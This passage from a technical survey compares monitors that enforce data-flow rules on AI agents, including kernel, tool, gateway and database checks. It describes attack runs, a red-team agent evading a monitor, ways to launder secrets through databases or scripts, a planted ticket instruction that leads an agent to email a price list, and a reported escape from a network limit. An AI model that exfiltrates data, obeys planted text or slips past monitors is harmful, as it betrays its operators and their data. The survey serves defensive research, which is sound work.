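In one example, an agent may read a confidential inventory of a company's servers and may upload a status report to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the company. The policy allows an upload only if the file's label is public. The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Inferred action | Report's label afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | `uploadNet(report, GitHub)` | Public | Allow |
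| Copy the inventory into the report | `copy(inventory, report)` | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | `uploadNet(report, GitHub)` | Sensitive | Block |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check on the command's text would have to treat them alike. Marking only the agent's context would not help either, because the model never read the inventory.

An agent might also copy the inventory into a temporary file and then into the report. Each copy keeps the sensitive label, so the same rule blocks the upload however many copies there are. If the agent instead copies a public template into another file, it can still upload that file.

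Dogwood, AWS's language for rules about past events, has more trouble with such chains. It keeps no labels on files, so a rule has to describe the sequence of copies that led to the upload. If there are *m* kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. With three kinds of action and up to four copies, that makes 120 patterns, and a fifth copy would get past them all. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block the file made from the public template. AWS's new sandbox, Strands Box, records which files a command reads and writes, but only for commands built into its own shell.

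### Tests of Tether

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering in simulated production systems. In the harmless runs, an agent worked only on a legitimate task, while in the attack runs it also pursued a harmful goal. They rebuilt each environment and replayed the agent's commands one at a time. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 5, once with auto mode's default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

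| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto mode, with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

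Auto mode did not detect attacks inside scripts when the command line didn't show what the script did. But on LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether did.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not called for, and seven involved connections to undeclared websites. In these cases Tether applied the policy correctly, and an organisation could set it to prompt the user instead of refusing. The other 17 came from reading confidential files. For example, a command that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file, so Tether treats the agent as having read the confidential ones and blocks later steps.

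A false-positive rate of 5% can still be a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand contains an attack, Tether would block about 50 harmless runs for each attack it stopped.

The results provide little evidence about the drawbacks of a taint rule for outbound actions, because the tested policy did not include one. It allowed or blocked uploads based on the data's confidentiality and destination, and used the untrusted label mainly to protect important files and administrator privileges. A policy author could add either taint rule in a line or two, but the strict rule would probably block many more harmless runs, since coding agents often read web pages and other people's code.

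The researchers also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so attacks not used in that process might succeed more often. However, they set each task's labels and permitted websites from the description of the legitimate work, without using the harmful goal.

Even a correct policy fails if Tether misses a system call or misinterprets it. Sistla and colleagues prove several properties of their policy, but the proofs assume that Tether infers actions correctly. To test the inference, they generated chains of file operations with known correct verdicts and carried out each step by a randomly chosen method. They also had an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash try to defeat Tether on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the researchers fixed gaps in the tracing.

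### What the tests left out

Tether's 100% figure covers only runs in which every command ran in the foreground and every action was one that Tether can model. The red-team test was limited in the same way, because another model discarded any command outside this scope.

Some of the excluded attacks break no data-flow rule, such as a malicious change to code that the agent was supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues say that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena can't be judged without inspecting the content, and that no formal monitor can handle them. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background programs or databases, whose internal workings Tether does not model. The researchers don't make clear what total these percentages are based on, but the excluded share is evidently large.

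The exclusions matter because an attacker can exploit them. If Tether can't follow data through a database, an agent could store a secret there and read it back without the label. Tether can close such routes by forbidding all background programs and database connections, and the researchers tested rules that do this. But starting servers and querying databases are normal work in these benchmarks, and the false-positive rates above don't count the legitimate actions these rules would block.

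The prototype also decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated websites in the tests, so a real deployment would need extra software to inspect the contents of most web requests. The tracing program slowed the experiments, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with a faster one.

### Checks in the operating system

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs need the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, so the check applies whether the agent does these things directly or through a script. ActPlane labels processes (running programs), files and network addresses. A process that reads a file of passwords gets the file's label and passes it on to anything it writes and any program it starts. A rule can then block any of these programs from connecting to an outside address.

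ActPlane checks each operation as it happens, whereas Tether stages a whole command. With 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's work. A rule's author has to choose the response carefully, because `block` prevents an operation, while `kill` ends the program only after the operation has taken place, which may be too late for an outbound action.

The researchers tested 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects, such as one requiring an agent to run tests before saving a version of the code. In 114 of the 190 test cases, the agent broke a rule directly, through a script, or through a harmless-looking file. ActPlane detected 77.2% of these violations. Three systems that checked only tool calls, including one based on FIDES, detected between 34% and 40% of them, and almost none of the violations made through harmless-looking files.

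ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 cases in which the agent had followed the rules. Most of its errors, both missed violations and wrong interventions, came from the rules, which a language model had translated from ordinary prose. After one round of corrections, the detection rate rose to 94.7%.

When ActPlane's refusal included which rule the agent had broken and how to comply, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of the detected cases, compared with 31.4% when the refusal included no explanation.

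In a separate test on 361 workplace tasks, an unprotected agent acted unsafely in 106, and ActPlane prevented the unsafe action in 78 of those. The other 28 cases involved harmful chat messages, harmful text in files, or changes inside another service, such as a database. The kernel can detect a connection to that service but not what the service does with the request.

The same limit applies to taint. If an agent reads its mail from a server, the kernel cannot tell a colleague's message from a stranger's. A policy can label the whole mail server as untrusted, but then reading any message taints the process, and ActPlane never removes a label from a process. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess without the labels. This is safe only if the new process receives no tainted data from the old one.

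### Checks inside the tool

Some organisations use tools that run on another company's computers, which they can't control. They usually rely on each tool's description, which may be wrong. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as only writing a file that also sends the file's size to an outside server.

The approach has two parts. A program analyses the tool's code in advance and lists the effects the tool could have, such as writing files or sending data over the network. The tool's developer then wraps each risky operation in a small sandbox, which checks the operation against a policy sent with the call. The analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every risky operation.

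Adam and colleagues compared this with three alternatives in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Their approach gave the right result in all six cases, code analysis alone in five, and a fixed sandbox around the whole tool server in three, no better than no protection. Six cases are too few to estimate how often the approach would fail, but they show why the policy has to change from call to call. In one scenario, the agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project, which is harmful only if the file contains a secret key. A fixed sandbox cannot distinguish the two versions.

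The tool's sandbox has no information about what the agent read before the call. In the prototype, a separate component called a policy oracle supplies the policy for each call, taking into account whether the session contains sensitive data. For a taint rule, the policy oracle would also have to track untrusted input. The sandbox filters web traffic only by domain name, so it can't let an agent read posts on a social network while blocking it from publishing one. Someone still has to verify that a remote tool server is running the analyzed code.

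### Checks at the data source

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a design that puts a gateway between the agent's tools and the system that holds the data. The gateway checks each request before it takes effect and each response before it enters the model's context. It can remove a confidential field from a customer record and pass on the rest. Outbound paths then matter less, because an agent can't directly send a value it never received.

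The researchers tested OBPE with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and requests. They counted a failure when protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, OBPE reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of tasks fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

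In four cases, the agent reconstructed a protected value that had never entered its context and included it in its answer. OBPE could not stop this because it does not check the agent's final reply. In another case, an agent learned something from the number of records that remained after filtering.

Millstone and colleagues assume complete mediation, so their guarantee does not cover an agent that can reach the data by another route. The gateway, unlike the kernel, may be able to identify who wrote a Jira ticket, but it cannot detect whether the agent has just read a hostile web page through another tool.

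A check inside the database can be even more precise. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, has released Data Flow Control, which rewrites an agent's query so that the database applies the rules while running it. In one example, an agent copies business expenses from a table of receipts into a tax record. US law allows only half of a meal's cost to be deducted, so one rule removes any expense from a meal receipt if more than 50% is claimed. Another rule requires every expense to come from an actual receipt, so the database rejects figures the agent made up.

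The same method could apply to taint. For example, a rule could prevent account numbers in a table of outside emails from entering a table of approved payees. Tether and ActPlane cannot tell these account numbers from others because they do not follow individual records through a database. The method also adds very little delay. In DAPLab's example, the rule increased a query's running time from 100 milliseconds to 100.11.

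Data Flow Control does not yet follow data between tool calls or across an agent's turns. If the agent reads an account number in one query and copies it into the next, the database has no record of where the number came from. A rule that requires a trusted source would still reject the number, but a rule that only excludes an untrusted source would let it through.

### Network limits and shared taint

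A network boundary can cover every program an agent starts, including those that never pass through a named tool, provided all their traffic goes through the boundary. It can limit which addresses they reach, but it often can't read encrypted contents, and an address alone doesn't show whether untrusted text led to the request. Network limits can also fail; according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got past one in September 2026.

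Each kind of check knows something that the others don't. Suppose an agent reads the vendor's document from a shared document service, then runs a script that queries the customer database and uploads the result to an outside website. The checks could observe the following:

| Where the check runs | The document arrives | The script queries the database | The script uploads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
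| Dispatcher for named tools | The document and its source | Only the command | Only the command |
| Operating system | A connection to the service | A connection to the database | A connection to the website |
| Inside the shell tool | Nothing | A connection to the database | The website's address |
| Gateway before the document service | The document and its author | Nothing | Nothing |
| Database | Nothing | The records used in the result | Nothing |
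| Network boundary | A connection to the service | A connection, if the database is on another machine | The website's address |

Enforcing a precise toxic-flow rule requires knowing that an outsider wrote the document, that the records are confidential and that the website is outside the company. No single check in the table has access to all three facts. The operating system could enforce a cruder rule by treating everything from the document service as untrusted and everything from the database as confidential, but this would block many harmless uploads.

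The alternative is for the checks to share what they know. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes a design of this kind for Cloudflare, a company that provides network services. It enforces rules both in the software that runs the agent's tools and at the network boundary. When an agent requests protected data, the system reduces the agent's capabilities before releasing the data:

1. The tool software obtains the data but holds it back from the agent.
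2. The system records a new, more restricted state for the whole task.
3. Every enforcement point adopts the new state and confirms that it has done so. The network boundary also closes or rechecks any open connections.
4. The tool software releases the data only after it has received all the confirmations. If one is missing, the data stays blocked.

This order closes the brief gap between when an agent receives a document and when the policy engine registers it. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment company's report with its own company's ledgers. Once it has read the protected data, it can no longer contact the payment company or outside support staff, but it can still post a summary to the finance team.

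The state can only become more restrictive during a task. Silverlock mainly addresses confidential data, but a task that begins with unclassified input also starts with restricted capabilities or does not start at all. An organisation could use the same mechanism for either taint rule by changing the state when untrusted text arrives.

The restriction applies to everything the agent does afterwards, as a taint mark on the whole context would, and Silverlock expects broad policies to block harmless work. The two boundaries also rely on shared state, so if the tool software wrongly classifies a stranger's document as trusted, the network boundary will treat the task as trusted too.

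## Who writes the rules and labels, and how errors are caught

Central enforcement spares developers from remembering a check in every tool, but somebody still has to decide which sources are untrusted, which files are confidential and what the rules forbid. This partly shifts the need for care from developers to the people who write the rules and labels. Palumbo and colleagues treat writing a correct policy as a separate duty, because FORGE can't supply a condition that the policy's writer left out. The people who write rules and labels work in fewer places, where colleagues can review their work, but a mistake there affects every agent the policy covers.

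### A correct rule and a wrong label

Suppose a software company runs an agent for its sales staff under the toxic-flow rule, then connects the agent to its support ticket system. The developer labels tickets as trusted because the system runs on the company's own server and only employees can log in. But customers open tickets by email, so anyone can write the text of one.

A salesperson asks the agent which customers have reported a recent fault. One of the tickets contains a planted instruction to send the confidential price list to an outside address, and the agent follows it. The marks on each event depend on how the developer labelled the tickets:

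| Event | Marks with the correct label | Marks with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| The salesperson's request | None | None |
| The tickets | Tainted | None |
| The call that opens the price list | Tainted | None |
| The price list | Tainted, secret | Secret |
| The email to the outside address | Tainted, secret: blocked | Secret: allowed |

The rule matches what the company wants, the monitor intercepts the email, and the policy engine correctly applies the rule to the facts it has. Because they depend on the same label, the strict taint rule would also allow the email, and the routing rule would let the planning model read the tickets directly. A confidentiality rule would still block the email, since it relies on the price list's label and the recipient.

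Requiring every outbound message to pass both a taint rule and a confidentiality rule gives some protection against labelling errors. Suppose a company mislabels 1% of its untrusted sources and 1% of its confidential files, and the errors are independent. Under the toxic-flow rule, either error lets through a leak involving an untrusted source and a confidential file, so the chance of missing such a leak is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If the message must pass both rules, the leak needs both errors, and the chance falls to 0.01², or 0.01%. However, requiring both rules also blocks more legitimate messages.

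Sometimes nobody assigns a label at all. FORGE treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so a source that nobody has listed as untrusted counts as trusted. An author could reverse this default with a rule such as:

```
UntrustedInput(x) :- FromTool(x), not TrustedSource(x).
```

Every tool result is now untrusted unless somebody has listed its source as trusted. Forgetting to list a source makes the agent less useful, and users will probably complain until someone fixes it. The rule would not have helped with the tickets, though, because the developer did label them.

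Tether, Sistla and colleagues' monitor for agents with a shell, also offers some protection against that mistake. It assigns starting labels by matching file names and network addresses against patterns. If several patterns match, it combines their labels into the least restrictive label that covers them all. A security team could therefore label the whole support server as untrusted, and a developer's pattern labeling it as trusted would not override that.

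The developer chose the wrong label by asking who ran the server instead of who could write to it. Once somebody notices, the company can correct the label and look for past damage. FORGE saves its event graph, so the company could rerun the rule on old sessions with the corrected label and list the emails the rule should have blocked.

### Rules written by hand

A rule can also have errors that are hard to see. The provenance policy that FORGE enforced on AgentDojo checks where each destination of a tainted message came from. If the destination field is empty, nothing fails the check, so the rule allows the call. Palumbo and colleagues added a second rule to block tainted calls with an empty destination field.

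Hand-written rules also need maintenance. The rules that make a coding agent run security scans before publishing refer to one product's editing and publishing tools, so applying the rules to another agent requires listing that agent's tools. A related rule blocks further edits once the agent has more than 1,000 lines of unscanned changes. The researchers chose that number for a demonstration and say it would need adjusting for larger projects.

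Realistic policies are long. Tether's benchmark policy has 24 rules, plus many lists of permitted addresses and exempt files. Sistla and colleagues compare writing such policies to writing them for SELinux, which enforces access rules in Linux and took the security community about five years to make practical.

### Translating rules from prose

Most organisations already have written rules for their staff, and FORGE can use a language model to translate them into Datalog. The translation takes place before the agent runs, so people can inspect the result. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support or misstate a condition. They propose two checks:

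- **Coverage** starts from the prose and looks for at least one rule that represents each requirement.
- **Faithfulness** starts from the rules and looks for a requirement in the prose that justifies each one.

For example, the toxic-flow rule, as written in prose, forbids sending a message to an outsider if untrusted input has influenced it and it carries sensitive data. If the translation omits the sensitive-data condition, the coverage check may still pass, because a rule exists for this requirement. The faithfulness check should fail, because the translated rule would also block messages without sensitive data, which the prose rule doesn't forbid. If the translation omits the whole requirement, only the coverage check can reveal the error.

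A check may also fail because the prose is ambiguous, and then someone has to decide what the organisation meant. Neither check gives a formal guarantee, because a person or a model still has to judge whether a sentence and a rule mean the same thing.

### What the customer service tests show

Palumbo and colleagues translated the written airline and retail policies in τ²-Bench, each hundreds of lines long, into several dozen rules apiece. The agents had the written policy in their prompts whether or not FORGE was enforcing the rules. Enforcement raised average success by about 7 percentage points in airline tasks and 1 point in retail. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts rose from 58.0% to 67.3% in airline and from 71.9% to 74.6% in retail.

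The improvement was concentrated in the cases where FORGE blocked something. The table counts each pairing of a task with one of the three models:

| Cases | Number | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, at least one action blocked | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, nothing blocked | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail, at least one action blocked | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
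| Retail, nothing blocked | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

This is good evidence that the rules corrected real mistakes, such as adding bags that the customer hadn't requested.

The rules tested with FORGE don't fully match the written policies. The airline and retail policies both tell the agent, in its prompt, to make only one tool call at a time, but nobody turned this instruction into a rule, so FORGE didn't enforce it. With FORGE, airline agents made several calls in 34.0% of the turns where they used tools, compared with 34.5% without it. In retail, the figures were 20.4% and 20.6%.

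Another rule requires the airline agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes a reservation, but any earlier confirmation in the conversation satisfies the rule, even one about a different reservation. So after a user agrees to one change, the rule also allows later changes that the user hasn't confirmed.

The benchmark's scores can miss such gaps because they depend mainly on the final state of the database. In 17 of the 1,368 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity. Thirteen of those runs still received full marks. An organisation that relied on task success to test its rules could overlook violations like these.

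### Letting a model draft the policy

Besides translating a policy, a model can draft one. Sistla and colleagues gave a language model the safety goals and a description of each environment and had it propose rules for Tether. They tested each draft on benchmark runs, checked that it met a fixed set of safety properties, and had the model revise it until it no longer blocked too much harmless work. The fixed properties matter because the easiest way to remove a false alarm is to add an exemption, and a model asked to reduce false alarms may add too many.

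Drafts like these need correction. In the tests of ActPlane, for example, most errors came from rules that a model had translated.

Conseca, a research system from 2025, uses a model to write a new policy for each task at runtime, because a general policy can't anticipate every request. If a user asks for a reply to one supplier, the agent should be able to write only to that supplier. Ordinary software can then enforce the policy strictly.

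Palumbo and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the generated policy expresses what the user wants. Strict enforcement doesn't help if the policy is wrong. They therefore designed FORGE so that its guarantee doesn't depend on policy generation, and they require the operator to finalize the policy before the agent starts. As a result, FORGE can't adapt automatically to a new kind of task. They describe verified generation of policies for individual tasks as an open problem.

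The results from TraceGrant's contracts are more encouraging. Its designers checked 97 contracts and found none that were too permissive, though that result is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. TraceGrant's model also writes each contract before the agent reads any outside text, and a system that generated policies afterwards would lose that protection.

### Checking rules before they run

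Some mistakes are visible in the rules themselves. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE denies the action and the permission has no effect. Whoever wrote one of the rules probably misunderstood something. A rule can also be redundant because a broader rule already covers everything it does. For example, a company that adopts the strict taint rule doesn't also need the toxic-flow rule. Keeping both does no immediate harm, but if someone later adds an exception to the toxic-flow rule so the agent can send a message, the strict taint rule will still block it.

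Palumbo and colleagues say that software can check a policy for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment, and can work out when the policy would block a given action. These analyses may be incomplete for fully recursive policies, and taint is usually defined recursively.

Other systems have similar tools or plan to add them. Millstone and colleagues, whose gateway OBPE sits in front of a company's data, say that Cedar's analysis tools can find conflicts, rules that have no effect and policies that deny everything. The tools can't check the parts of an OBPE policy that filter records or hide fields, and OBPE's released prototype doesn't run the tools. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei has no such static analysis, which matters more because one Rei rule can outrank another.

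None of these tools can detect whether a consistent policy is the one the organisation wanted. For example, if the only rule about email allows all email to outsiders, they will find no contradiction.

### What Tether's proofs establish

A proof can go further. Tether's policies are written in Lean, the proof checker that Garby and colleagues used for LLMbda. The policy's author describes a state that must never occur and tries to prove that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, can reach it.

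Suppose the bad state is one in which the agent's context has the label Secret, the highest of Tether's four confidentiality levels. The level below it is Sensitive. Write *c* for the label of the context and ℓ for the label of anything new that the agent reads. In outline, the proof is:

1. At the start, the context contains nothing secret, so c ⊑ Sensitive.
2. Only two kinds of action add to the context, reading a file and receiving data from the network. The policy allows either one only if ℓ ⊑ Sensitive.
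3. The new label is c ⊔ ℓ. Since neither part is above Sensitive, the combination isn't either.
4. Each allowed action therefore preserves the property, so it holds after any number of them.

Sistla and colleagues use a language model to write the proof or find a counterexample, a sequence of allowed actions that reaches the bad state. Lean checks the result, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false proof. They proved seven properties of the benchmark policy, including that secret data never leaves the local network and that the agent can't gain administrator privileges after reading untrusted text.

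They also proved general facts about the policy language. For example, adding a permissive rule can never cancel an existing denial, and reordering the rules makes no difference. These facts make a long policy easier to edit safely.

The proofs assume that Tether correctly infers what each command did, and they don't establish that the labels are right. If someone labels the price list as public, every property can still hold while the agent uploads it. Exemptions can have the same effect. One property allows sensitive data to reach only local addresses and a list of approved application services. If someone adds an outside website to that list, the agent can send sensitive data there without violating the property.

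A proof of safety also doesn't show that the agent can do any work, because a policy that denied every action would satisfy all seven properties. So the researchers tested the policy on harmless runs too.

### Errors that appear only in use

Default denial exposes a missing permission, as in the earlier calendar tool example, but it doesn't correct an overly broad permission or a wrong label. In the ticket example, a company might deny by default but permit email from an untainted context. The agent could still send the price list, because the context appears untainted.

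Logs can help after a failure. AgenticRei records the policy version, which rule matched, and who issued any credentials. Joshi and colleagues note that fully reproducing a decision would also require the facts supplied with the request, which the log doesn't keep. It records the names of attributes but not their values. The log also isn't tamper-evident, so someone who gained access to it might alter an entry without leaving a trace.

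An investigator would need those missing facts to trace a labelling error. They could tell from the log that the right version of the right rule had allowed the email, but they would need the label on the tickets to find out why.

### Who may change a rule

In many companies, different people build an agent and take responsibility for the data it uses. Under OBPE, the data's owner sets the most that any agent may do, and the agent's builder can only tighten that limit.

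Every request starts as denied. Only a rule from the owner can make it eligible to go ahead, and then either policy can block it or hold it for approval. The owner's and builder's limits combine so that the result satisfies both, as in this illustration:

| | Owner's policy | Builder's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects the agent may read | A and B | B and C | B |
| Most records per request | 100 | 500 | 100 |
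| Customers' phone numbers | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |

The builder asked for project C, more records and the phone numbers, but gets none of them. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a builder's policy can never extend what the owner allows. A person who approves a held request can't overrule the owner either.

Tether's language has a similar feature. A policy can require another policy, and it then can't allow anything the required policy denies. A security team could write the required policy and let each project add its own rules.

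This arrangement leaves some decisions to people who are better placed to make them. The ticket system's owner probably knows that customers write the tickets, while a developer connecting the system to an agent may not. But the owner can still set the limit too high, and nobody can work out the right limit by analyzing the rules.

OBPE's default also favours access when an agent has no policy of its own, because only the owner's policy then applies. A builder who forgets to write a policy therefore creates an agent with the widest access that the owner permits. An owner who wants to avoid this has to keep the general limit low or refuse requests from agents without a registered policy.

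### Limits relaxed step by step

Policies also change after deployment, usually in response to complaints. Each time a rule blocks legitimate work, someone has a reason to ask for an exception or a higher limit. These changes can lead to the authority creep that Joshi and colleagues warn about, and the company may keep supervising a high-risk agent as if it were still in a cautious trial.

Small increases in an agent's authority add up quickly. If a company lets an agent pay up to $10,000 without approval and raises the limit by 20% every three months, the limit will be about $43,000 after two years, though no single increase looks dramatic. If a payment later goes wrong, the product team may be responsible for the model, the engineers for the infrastructure and the compliance department for the policy, so nobody can establish who gave the agent that much authority.

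Exceptions can accumulate in the same way. In tests of Tether, Sistla and colleagues allowed an agent to write to a protected folder if its task explicitly required it, and each exception applied only to that task. A company that added every such exception to its general policy would gradually remove the protection for all tasks.

Joshi and colleagues reply that each change should itself be governed, which is why they want such limits in the policy. This addresses changes that nobody decided on, but a committee could still approve eight reasonable increases in a row. Reviewers therefore also need to compare the current policy with the original, not just with the previous version.

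A fixed outer limit helps with that. Under OBPE, a builder can relax the agent's own policy repeatedly, but only within what the data's owner allows. Going further requires the owner's decision. AgenticRei has no equivalent yet, although its designers see such a limit as the structural remedy for authority creep.
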